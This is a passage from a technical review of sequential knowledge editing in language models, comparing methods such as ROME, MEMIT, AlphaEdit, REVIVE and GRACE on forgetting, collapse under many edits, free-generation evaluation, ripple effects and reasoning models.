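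In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported that both losses typically grow slowly for a while and then become nearly total at once. ROME reaches that point very early. In tests for *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), none of its earlier edits still worked after 25 edits, in either GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. MEMIT kept all its edits in GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. Part of ROME's trouble may come from an avoidable design detail. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), Xu, Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that traced ROME's failures to its use of two different key vectors.

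The two losses do not always occur together. *Sequential Knowledge Editing Breaks a Model's Ability to Tell Good Evidence from Bad* (2026) reports on five combinations of model and method after 1,000 edits. Three scored between 21% and 28% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%: AlphaEdit on Qwen, MEMIT on Mistral and an aggressive form of fine-tuning on Mistral. Yet every edit still worked and answers about neighbouring subjects looked normal, so a developer who tested only the edits would not have noticed the drop in general ability. The experiment gave MEMIT fewer text samples than its published setting, which may have contributed to its failure on Mistral, though it still scored 60.5% on Qwen.

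Performance drops sooner when the edits are harder. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested edits that consist of free text instead of single facts, and in runs of 500 edits the older methods' scores on general language tasks collapsed rapidly. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) examined edits to several facts about the same subject, which share a key. Its own method scored 67.3% overall on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 such edits and 59.2% after 40. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B eventually declined, though at different points.

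### How a later edit undoes an earlier one

The two-by-two memory from the previous section shows how forgetting arises. After its first edit, the matrix W had the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It returned (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as required, but it also returned (0, 1.4) for a second key, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the developer now edits the second fact back to its old value, (0.6, 0.8). The gap is (0.6, −0.6), and the smallest update gives a matrix with the rows

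(0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, 0.52)

The second key now returns the right value, but the first returns (0.36, 0.64), which is 36% of the way back to its value before any editing.

A matrix with the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25) satisfies both requests exactly, so they do not conflict. A batch edit that treated both as strict requirements would have found this matrix. The sequential editor missed it because its second update did not account for the first key.

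### Matching the batch result step by step

In their November 2026 paper, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues show that sequential editing can reach the batch solution exactly. They use MEMIT's objective. For t edits with keys kᵢ and gaps rᵢ, with the gaps measured on the original weights, its solution is

Δₜ = BₜAₜ⁻¹

where Aₜ = λ₁Σkᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and Bₜ = λ₁Σrᵢkᵢᵀ. A new edit with key k and gap r adds one term to each sum. Since Bₜ = ΔₜAₜ and Aₜ = Aₜ₊₁ − λ₁kkᵀ, the new solution is

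Δₜ₊₁ = (ΔₜAₜ + λ₁rkᵀ)Aₜ₊₁⁻¹ = Δₜ + λ₁(r − Δₜk)kᵀAₜ₊₁⁻¹

The matrix A contains all the earlier keys, so the update disturbs them as little as possible. The term r − Δₜk is the part of the gap that earlier edits have not closed. A stays the same size, so memory use does not grow with the number of edits. Compared with MEMIT, the method adds only a copy of the original weights, which takes about 0.2 GB for each edited layer of LLaMA3-8B.

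The experiments applied 10,000 edits, one at a time, to four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits. The share of working edits dropped sharply, and so did the model's accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive. With the batch-equivalent update, the model edited by AlphaEdit still gave the new answer for 92.5% of the edited prompts and 71.4% of paraphrases after 10,000 edits.

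On Qwen3-8B, the share of working edits from MEMIT with the same kind of update fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. The model's MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, so the model had not collapsed. An ordinary batch edit with the same 10,000 facts also reached 91.3%, so applying the edits in sequence caused no additional failures. The failures reflect how many facts this objective can store in those layers.

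The equivalence depends on how the developer implements the update. The fastest version revises the inverse of A at each step, and rounding errors build up until only 81.2% of the 10,000 edits work. Computing the weights again from A, B and the original model avoids this. The proof also assumes that keys and gaps stay fixed, but standard MEMIT changes several layers in turn, and each change alters the keys in the layers above. Losing the guarantee made little difference in that setting. The batch edit reached 92.1%, while the sequential version reached 89.7% with target values from the original model and 93.8% with target values from the current one.

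### How fast the weights can grow

To explain why other methods fail, Liu and colleagues derive limits on how large the edited matrix can become. With λ₁ and λ₂ set to 1, the three kinds of update are:

| Update rule | Change at step t | Upper bound on total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits (MEMIT) | rkᵀ(kkᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ | Cᵣ · t / (2√λₘᵢₙ) |
| Earlier keys regularise the update | rkᵀAₜ⁻¹ | (CᵣCₖ / α)(1 + log t) |
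| Batch-equivalent | (r − Δk)kᵀAₜ⁻¹ | CᵣCₖ / α |

Cᵣ and Cₖ are the maximum lengths of a gap and a key. λₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, and α is larger when the keys cover all directions more evenly.

The logarithm appears because A grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits, t, so its inverse and the size of each step shrink like 1/t. Ten thousand steps of sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 9.8, compared with 10,000 if every step had size 1, and the next ten thousand add only 0.7. The batch-equivalent rule does better still because it subtracts what earlier edits have contributed, so repeating the same request soon adds almost nothing.

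Measurements fit this ranking. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked one layer of GPT-J over 10,000 MEMIT edits. The norm of the layer's weight matrix, a measure of overall size, rose from 106 to 20,947 without levelling off. In the batch-equivalent run on Qwen3-8B, the norm of the layer that grew most rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

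A method may not reach these upper bounds, because successive changes can partly cancel out. The bounds also assume that keys and gaps stay below fixed limits, but both can grow with the weights once a model begins to break. Liu and colleagues observed explosive growth in that phase. The assumption is safer for the batch-equivalent rule, which takes keys and gaps from the original model.

Nor does a bounded norm prove that the model still works. Xu and colleagues' method, MOSE, multiplies the weights by a rotation R instead of adding a change to them:

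W′ = RW, where RᵀR = I

MOSE rotates the weight matrix, which leaves its norm unchanged however many edits follow. A random rotation would also preserve the norm but would scramble the layer's output, so MOSE has to pick the rotation that best stores the new values while preserving the outputs for old keys. After 4,000 single edits to LLaMA3-8B, 98.9% of MOSE's CounterFact edits worked, compared with 90.2% for AlphaEdit. A steady norm may help, but it also matters which directions in the matrix an edit changes.

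### Restricting the directions of an edit

AlphaEdit, which Fang and others introduced in 2024, restricts edits to directions that the old keys do not use. It computes a projection P such that PK₀ = 0 and applies ΔP instead of Δ. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the output for every old key stays the same. Suppose the old keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the new fact has the key (0.6, 0, 0.8). Only the third direction is free. An update of r times (0, 0, 1.25) stores the new fact exactly, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and it has no effect on the old keys. If the new key were (0.995, 0, 0.1), the factor would have to be 10, and the edit would strongly disturb any other input that uses the third direction.

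In a real model, the old keys leave hardly any direction completely unused. AlphaEdit estimates these keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and a key in LLaMA3-8B has 14,336 entries, so 100,000 keys would normally span the whole space. AlphaEdit therefore has to treat directions that the keys barely use as if they were unused. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that this makes the projection only approximate, and that earlier work measured how the resulting leakage builds up over successive edits.

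Zhang and colleagues' method, REVIVE, protects directions that are important in the weights themselves. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part maps one input direction v to one output direction u, with a strength σ called the singular value. In LLaMA3-8B's feed-forward layers, the strongest parts, which make up 5% of the summed singular values, alone recovered about 63% of the model's score on four language tasks. Some of that score may come from guessing, since most of the tasks have only two possible answers. In a second, more convincing test, adding random noise of a fixed size to the strongest directions sharply reduced performance, while adding it to the weakest did little harm.

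They then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in groups of 100. Performance began to fall after about 1,000, and by the end the strongest directions had turned almost at right angles to their original positions. The timing does not quite settle which came first, because the researchers' overall measure of these directions dropped sharply only after about 1,500 edits. REVIVE provides better evidence, since it changes the suspected cause. It removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to a protected direction:

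ΔW_safe = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, summed only over i > k and j > k

where αᵢⱼ is the update's strength from input direction j to output direction i, and k is the number of protected directions. For example, let W have strengths 10 and 1 along the two axes, and let an update have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). If REVIVE protects the first axis, only the 4 remains.

After 10,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA3-8B, 83.5% of MEMIT's edits worked with REVIVE, compared with less than 0.1% without it. Models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their score on general language tasks. With MEMIT alone, scores on those tasks had fallen to nearly zero by 3,000 edits, and with AlphaEdit they collapsed after about 8,000.

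In the longest run, AlphaEdit with REVIVE made 20,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, and the new answer was more likely than the old one for 97.5% of them. But the neighbour score fell from 89.7% in the unedited model to 57.7%. A collapsed model scored about 48%, so the edited model had lost most of its ability to keep similar subjects apart. Protecting more directions preserves more of this ability but makes the edits less effective. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, raising the protected share from 5% to 30% improved the neighbour score from 60% to 72% but lowered the paraphrase score from 86% to 68%.

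SPHERE, which Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, introduced, uses a similar filter but has a different justification. The researchers calculated a quantity called hyperspherical energy, which is high when many neurons' weight vectors point in similar directions. In runs of 5,000 edits with six methods, editing failures coincided with sharp changes in this energy. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a large change in energy implies at least a certain disturbance of the old outputs. The reverse does not follow, so a steady energy is no guarantee. The filter itself is

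ΔW(I − αUUᵀ)

where the columns of U are the strongest input directions. Setting α to 1 removes these directions from the update, and a smaller α only weakens them. In the two-by-two example, α = 1 would remove the first column and leave the rows (0, 2) and (0, 4). SPHERE is therefore less strict than REVIVE, which also protects output directions.

On LLaMA3-8B, SPHERE maintained the model's scores on four general tasks through 15,000 edits, but only 52.9% of the CounterFact edits worked at the end, and the share of correct answers about neighbouring subjects had dropped from 18.1% to 5.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers stopped at 5,000 edits because further edits caused severe collapse with every method. By then, 60.8% of SPHERE's CounterFact edits worked, compared with 43.9% for AlphaEdit.

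### Why the breaking points disagree

Several of these papers tested AlphaEdit on LLaMA3-8B, with very different results.

| Source | Edits per step | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | CounterFact | Fails after about 2,000 edits |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 | CounterFact | 90.2% of edits work after 4,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | CounterFact | General ability collapses after about 8,000 |
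| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | ZsRE | 90.6% of edits work after 10,000 |
| Liu, Gu and colleagues | 100 | ZsRE | 86.6% of edits work after 15,000 |
| Liu, Gu and colleagues | 100 | CounterFact | 4.4% of edits work after 15,000 |

One reason is group size. Ten thousand edits in groups of 100 change the weights only 100 times, and the editor can resolve conflicts within each group. The dataset also matters. ZsRE requires much less change, because the unedited model already gives the required answer to about 35% of its questions, compared with fewer than 1% of CounterFact prompts. These factors do not explain everything, because the first two rows have the same group size and dataset. *MEMOIR* (2025) even reports that only 2% of AlphaEdit's ZsRE edits worked after 7,000 had been made. Settings that the papers only partly describe, or differences in code, probably account for the rest.

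A statement such as "this method supports 10,000 edits" therefore means little without the group size and the dataset. The results also cover a narrow range of model sizes. Xu and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters. Liu, Gu and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model, but only to measure running time, 6% of which came from the SPHERE filter. It is unclear whether larger models would tolerate more edits.

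### Keeping fixes outside the original weights

If changing the weights is what damages the model, a developer can leave them alone and store the fixes separately. Something then has to decide, for each question, whether a stored fix applies. This part is the router, and the main methods differ mostly in how it works:

- SERAC, from 2022, keeps a list of edits. A trained classifier compares each question with the list and sends matching questions to a second model.
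- GRACE, from 2023, stores a key and a value for each edit. If the model's internal vector for a question is close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value.
- WISE, from 2024, trains its edits into a copy of one feed-forward matrix, the side memory, and uses either the copy or the original for each question.
- MEMOIR also trains a separate memory, but each edit uses only a small subset of the memory's weights, which depends on the question's activations.

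Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REPAIR*, describe the routing rule for side memories of this kind. Let a(x) be the layer's activations for question x, W the original matrix and W′ the edited copy. The router calculates

score(x) = ‖a(x)(W′ − W)‖

and uses the edited copy if the score exceeds a threshold. Training pushes the score up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones. Their own method keeps several side memories and checks how often each one fails. When the failure rate is too high, it deletes the worst memory and trains a new one on the examples that went wrong.

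Liu and colleagues compared the older methods with their own after 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts | Memory (GB) | Inference time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 37 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 36 | 0.55 |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 37 | 0.38 |
| MEMOIR | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 39 | 0.47 |
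| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 36 | 0.32 |

The score of 21.6 on unrelated prompts is probably the unedited model's score, since SERAC and GRACE don't change its weights. SERAC's results look as if its router never sends anything to the memory. GRACE matches the exact wording of an edit but misses most paraphrases because their vectors are too far from the stored key. Editing the weights generalised much better here, with only a small loss on unrelated prompts.

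On ZsRE, the memory methods decline gradually. In *MEMOIR*'s own tests, the share of WISE edits that worked fell from 59% after 7,000 edits to 43% after 15,000. MEMOIR's share fell from 92% to 87% on the edited questions and from 85% to 78% on paraphrases. GRACE stayed at 99% or more on the edited questions and at about 30% on paraphrases. All three methods preserved at least 98% of the answers to unrelated questions, so none collapsed as MEMIT did.

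Routing gets harder as the memory fills up because the router has to distinguish between more and more similar entries (*HoReN*, 2026). Suppose an unrelated question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any given entry by mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false match is then 0.1% with 100 entries, 9.5% with 10,000 and 39% with 50,000. A stricter threshold reduces these errors but makes the router miss more paraphrases, as GRACE does. Wang and colleagues give an example of a false match from an earlier method. After an edit about an athletics competition launched in 2006, the model answered "2006" when asked when season 5 of *Ruby* comes out.

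A second check may help. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, a search retrieves a stored edit and a separate step checks whether it applies. But it is hard to tell how well such checks work. The study in which ROME collapsed within 25 edits also tested increasingly careful routers on current benchmarks. The gains were statistically significant, but closer examination showed that they were not what they had seemed.

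Storage grows with the number of edits if each one has its own entry. *LadderEdit* (2026), which considers up to 50,000 edits, gives every edit a cheap, compressed entry and reserves exact storage for the difficult ones. With N edits, of which K are difficult, the total is

M = N·P_r + K(P_E − P_r)

where P_r and P_E are the sizes of a compressed and an exact entry. As an illustration, a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix of LLaMA3-8B takes 18,432 numbers, and a change of rank eight takes 147,456. Storing 50,000 edits at rank eight would take 7.4 billion numbers, nearly as many as the model has parameters. If only a tenth of them needed rank eight, the total would be about 1.6 billion.

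Searching the memory would add less than 3% to the model's computation, even if it happened at every token. Comparing one vector of 4,096 numbers with 50,000 stored keys takes about 0.4 billion arithmetic operations, while the model itself needs about 16 billion per token. For most of these methods, recognising which questions an edit applies to is a bigger problem than storage or speed.

### Comparison with periodic retraining

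The usual alternative to making thousands of edits is to train a new version of the model now and then. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 1.3 million GPU-hours, according to Meta's model card. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to that model in 9 hours on a single GPU, but they used the version of the editing method that accumulates rounding errors. The accurate version has to invert a large matrix for every edit and would probably take about as long as MEMIT, which needed 16 hours. With either version, editing uses tens of thousands of times less computation than pretraining. But pretraining teaches the model far more than 10,000 facts, so this comparison matters only to a developer who needs nothing from a new model beyond those edits.

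Further training from the existing weights is a more realistic alternative to editing, but these papers do not compare the two fairly. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on one fact after another, none of the edits worked after 300 steps. Developers would normally train on many facts at once, mixed with other text, which avoids much of this forgetting.

An edited or retrained model takes up as much storage as the original. The developer should also keep the original weights, because restoring them undoes every edit at once. Undoing one fix among thousands is harder. With GRACE, the developer deletes an entry. With the batch-equivalent method, the developer can subtract that edit's terms from A and B and recompute the weights, which gives exactly the model that would have resulted without the edit. This requires saving each edit's key and gap, about 0.7 GB per layer for 10,000 edits.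 With MEMIT in its ordinary sequential form, subtracting an old change does not have the same effect, because the editor calculated every later change with the old one in place. To remove a single fact from a retrained model, the developer has to correct the data and train again.

A developer who keeps the original weights and the list of edits could also avoid sequential editing by collecting corrections for a week and then recomputing the whole batch from the original model. The limit would then be how many facts one batch can hold. On Qwen3-8B, about one edit in 80 was lost with 1,000 facts and one in 11 with 10,000.

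## How edited models behave in ordinary use

Most published success rates for edits come from short tests that give the model part of the answer. When an edited model has to write the whole answer, success on one benchmark falls from about 96% to 38.5%. Edits do even worse on questions that depend on the new fact without asking for it directly. Putting the new fact into the prompt usually works better than writing it into the weights, though probably not for correcting faults in a model's habits or skills.

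### Teacher forcing and free generation

Free generation means that the model continues from its own earlier tokens, as in ordinary use. Under teacher forcing, the testing program feeds in the correct answer's tokens instead, whatever the model would have written. For a question q with the correct answer y₁ … yₙ, the usual editing score is the share of positions i at which

the most likely token after (q, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) is yᵢ

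Teacher forcing is useful in training, where the correct text is available. A real question comes without it.

For example, one benchmark asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is "Horacio Coppola". Treat each name as one token, and suppose the edited model starts with "Walter". The program counts one error, replaces "Walter" with "Horacio" and asks for the next token. The model may well continue with "Coppola", which gives the edit a score of 50%. A user would have read "Walter" and some other surname. Teacher forcing also ends the test after the second token, so the score doesn't reflect anything the model would have added.

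### Where the published success rates go

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 general-knowledge questions. They edited only answers that the model had got wrong, so the edits corrected real errors, whereas CounterFact inserts false statements. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, which then answered freely, and a second language model judged the answer. On Llama-2-7B-chat, six editing methods produced correct answers 38.5% of the time on average, ranging from 1.2% for GRACE to 61.1% for FT-M, a form of fine-tuning.

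The new questions in QAEdit explain little of this drop, since changing the test also lowered scores on two older datasets. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. The scores are percentages.

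| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, matching tokens | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Free generation, cut to the right length, matching tokens | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
| The same, scored by a judge model | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Free generation until the model stops, judge model | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
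| The same, with task instructions before the question | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Most of ROME's decline in the first four rows comes from letting the model decide when to stop, and less than two points come from teacher forcing, the factor singled out in the paper's abstract. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. One wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Teacher forcing inflates scores more when instructions come before the question. In that setting, switching to free generation lowered ROME's score by 8 points and WISE's by 25, even with the answer cut to the right length.

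Many of these edits had therefore stored the fact but left the model unable to finish its answer properly, which may be easier to fix than a missing fact. With instructions before the question and the answer cut to the right length, the judge accepted 78.3% of ROME's answers, much better than 55.6% but still well below the published figures. ROME would achieve roughly 78.3% if the model always stopped in time.

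Edits succeeded much less often when many were made in a row. After 1,000 consecutive QAEdit edits, models gave the new answer 9.3% of the time, averaged over all methods and models. FT-M did best with 40.5%, but the models it edited scored only 0.4% to 20.4% on unrelated questions. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

### Half a million real changes

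In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested methods on real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. They compared snapshots from February to July 2024 and turned new and altered entries into 506,035 question-answer pairs, divided into eight periods. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, also includes rephrased questions, questions in the voice of characters such as a pirate, questions about similar facts that the edits should leave unchanged, and questions that combine two updates. Before any update, the five models tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, failed on about 82% of the pairs.

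ROME and MEMIT broke Llama-2-7B within a few hundred updates. WISE avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell back to the unedited model's level within 10,000 updates. Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small adapter added to the weights, did better for about 100,000 updates, then declined to its starting level or below. Averaging the adapter's weights with earlier ones after each period prevented most of this forgetting, and the model kept learning new facts through all eight periods.

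The fine-tuning runs made ten passes over each period's facts, while the editing methods were applied to the facts one after another, so part of the gap may come from the difference in schedule. But a developer with a month of changes to make can choose the fine-tuning schedule. This comparison is also fairer to fine-tuning than one in which the model is trained on one fact after another.

Retrieval worked best. The program stores each update as text, searches for the two entries closest in meaning to the user's question, and puts them into the prompt. Accuracy on the stored questions was nearly perfect, as expected when the prompt contains the question and its answer. It was 78.6% on rephrased questions and 66.2% on those in a character's voice. Accuracy on older updates declined as the store filled up. Answering took at most twice as long as before.

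Retrieval hardly helped with questions that combine two updates. One such question is who makes the product that podcasts are named after. Answering it requires one entry linking podcasts to the iPod and another linking the iPod to Apple, but the question doesn't mention the iPod. The search found both entries in only 10% of cases, and Thede and colleagues report that models struggled to combine them even when it did.

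### Why retrieval suits facts better than habits

A search can match a question to the relevant fact because a fact fits into a sentence and the question usually names its subject. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* found that a simple retrieval method, SCR, outperformed every weight-editing method tested. This held for single facts and, in nearly all settings, for events that involve several people and details.

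The search has nothing to match when the fault is a habit, such as overlooking the word "not", because the habit can affect a question about any subject. The developer could put a warning into every prompt, but this helps only if the model can follow the warning reliably, and that requires nearly the same ability the model lacks. The same applies to a weakness in arithmetic or a tendency to agree with the user. Worked examples in the prompt may help with some of these faults, but they make every request longer.

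The benchmarks where retrieval does better than editing are tests of factual knowledge, so they provide little evidence on whether changing the weights is a good way to repair habits and skills. They do weaken the case for editing facts into the weights when a developer controls the surrounding software and can accept slower answers.

### One new fact and its consequences

Suppose that a company called Orvik makes the Falk bicycle, and that its finance chief, Peter Lund, has replaced Anna Holm as chief executive. The edit request contains one prompt, "The chief executive of Orvik is", and one answer, "Peter Lund". The consequences reach further:

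| Should change | Should stay the same | Unclear from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs Orvik | Who founded Orvik | Who is finance chief now |
| Which company Lund runs | Who ran Orvik before Lund | Whether Holm is still on the board |
| Who runs the maker of the Falk | Where Holm was born | Whether Lund lives near the head office |
| Where Orvik's chief executive studied | Who runs Orvik's competitors | Whether Orvik will drop Holm's plans |
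| Whether Holm runs Orvik | What the Falk is | When the change took effect |

The usual tests of reliability and paraphrase cover the first entry in the left column, and locality tests cover some of the middle column.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of an edit's effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers several thousand edits and checks six things: logical consequences such as the reverse relation, two kinds of two-step question, other names for the subject, other correct entries in a list, and unrelated properties of the subject. They counted only edits that had taken effect and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

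Average scores for weight-editing methods were between 38% and 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the subject. They carried over less often to logical consequences, especially for famous subjects, about which a model knows many connected facts. For ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to pass edits on to connected facts, also treats logical consequences as the hardest category.

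Simply starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact did better. On edits to random subjects in LLaMA-7B, it scored 82.5% and ROME scored 48.7%. Cohen and colleagues examined cases where ROME failed on that model and found that the old answer came back in only about a fifth of them. More often, the model wrote something like "unknown" or gave a wrong or unrelated answer. A developer who looked only for the old answer would miss most of the failures.

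### Questions that need two steps

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on questions that need two to four facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister, the model should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the Prime Minister. In GPT-J, MEMIT stored 96.2% of the edited facts, and the model could recall every fact needed for the longer question in 91.3% of cases, but it answered only 7.0% of the longer questions correctly. Before editing, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the original versions correctly, so it was already weak at this task, but editing removed most of the ability it had.

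This may be because ROME and MEMIT edit only middle layers. In the question about the Prime Minister's spouse, the name "Sunak" becomes available only after those layers have run, which may be too late to look up his wife. If the edited fact is needed in the second step, its subject doesn't appear in the question, and the edited layer may never receive the right key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the two cases separately for this kind of edit.

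When the model writes out its steps, the missing name appears in the text and the model gets another pass through all its layers. This raised ROME's score on GPT-J from 7.4% to 19.9%, about half the unedited model's score. Zhong and colleagues also propose MeLLo, which stores the edits as text, splits the question into smaller ones and checks each tentative answer against the stored edits. It outperformed the methods that edit weights by a wide margin. Splitting the question also addresses the weakness that WikiBigEdit exposed, because each smaller question names the subject needed to search for the relevant edit.

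Edited models may give the new answer without having learned the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added tests with negated questions and fact-checking, and concluded that leading methods often succeed through shortcuts. In the Orvik example, a shortcut might link the company's name to "Peter Lund" so strongly that the model names him even when asked who does *not* run it.

### Longer texts

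An edit has many more chances to cause problems in an article about its subject than in a short answer. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write two passages, one about the edited subject and one about something closely connected to it. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second passage might be about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands.

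ROME raised Llama-2-7B-chat's agreement with the edit in the passage about the subject from 2.2 to 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, but agreement with other known facts fell from 3.5 to 1.9. IKE, which puts the edit into the prompt, scored 4.7 for the edit and 3.4 for other facts, so it conveyed most of the edit with almost no loss elsewhere. Short tests did not predict these results. Their correlation was at most 0.17 with agreement with the edit and close to zero with agreement with other facts.

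Some of the errors were strange. After an edit changed the composer Benedetto Marcello's occupation to jazz musician, the model named his parents "Antonino and Teresa Jazz". Another edited model credited the iPod to Nintendo and, one sentence later, to Apple. After an edit changed Milan's location to Japan, the generated passage gradually turned into a description of Tokyo.

A classifier trained mainly on GPT-4's ratings produced the scores above, and the human raters in the survey agreed with each other only weakly. In a separate exercise, people marked whether each passage supported or contradicted particular facts. They agreed with each other more, and their answers led to the same conclusion about ROME. But not every contradicted fact is an error, since some edits should change other facts, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, the park around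 it would presumably be there too.

### When nobody can say what should change

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that the right consequences of an edit are often undefined. For example, an edit might state that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer one. An edit request also lacks the context a person would use to interpret it, such as its date and source. Reasonable readers with different background beliefs could draw different conclusions from the same request.

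The right-hand column of the Orvik table has the same problem. Companies often fill a vacant finance post quickly, but sometimes the new chief executive does both jobs for months. A good answer would express some uncertainty, but a benchmark with one correct answer per question can't reward that.

To get a clear standard, the researchers built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the graduates of school A become architects, compared with 10% of those of school B. If a model is 95% sure that someone attended A, its probability that the person is an architect should be

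0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67

After an edit that makes it 95% sure of B, the probability should be

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13

Hase and colleagues trained a Transformer with 83 million parameters on text about such a world and edited it with a small LoRA update. The edits themselves always worked, but when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the right answer 1% of the time. The model was tiny and the experiment used only one editing method, so larger models may do better, as they acknowledge. But the result rules out uncertainty about the correct consequences as an explanation for the failures on other benchmarks, because here those consequences were known exactly.

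The problem of definition is probably worse for repairs of behaviour. A developer who wants a model to agree less readily with its users has to decide what the model should do when the user is right, upset or an expert in the subject. The repair set can include examples of each, but no logical rule determines the right response in the cases in between.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives the old fact more opportunities to return. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows that after an edit changed a model's answer about who is president, placing the words "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the question was enough to bring back the original answer. This fits the earlier evidence that an edit can override a fact without removing it.

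A reasoning model can produce such a reminder by itself. If each mention of the fact independently had a 95% chance of using the new form, ten mentions would all be right only about 60% of the time.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, with free generation and a judge model. These are the results after sequential edits from ZsRE, in percent:

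| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

On the related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, AlphaEdit reached 69.5% on edited questions and 55.5% on paraphrases. Individual cases suggest that it did worse on the reasoning model because the edited model could produce the right next token but then returned to the outdated fact in its reasoning, or invented an explanation to reconcile the old and new facts. The study does not report how often this happened, and the two models also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the reasoning.

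Ten ROME edits also lowered the reasoning model's scores on mathematics tests by an average of 2.7 points, and after 100 edits its accuracy was close to zero. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, its accuracy was almost unchanged.

*CRANE* (2026) describes a similar conflict in reasoning models that also take images. When an edit contradicted the picture, the written reasoning cited the picture and rejected the edit, even when the edit was correctly stored. This counts as a failure when the edit is a deliberately false one made for testing. In ordinary use, a developer might prefer a model whose answers follow a photograph over a stored claim.

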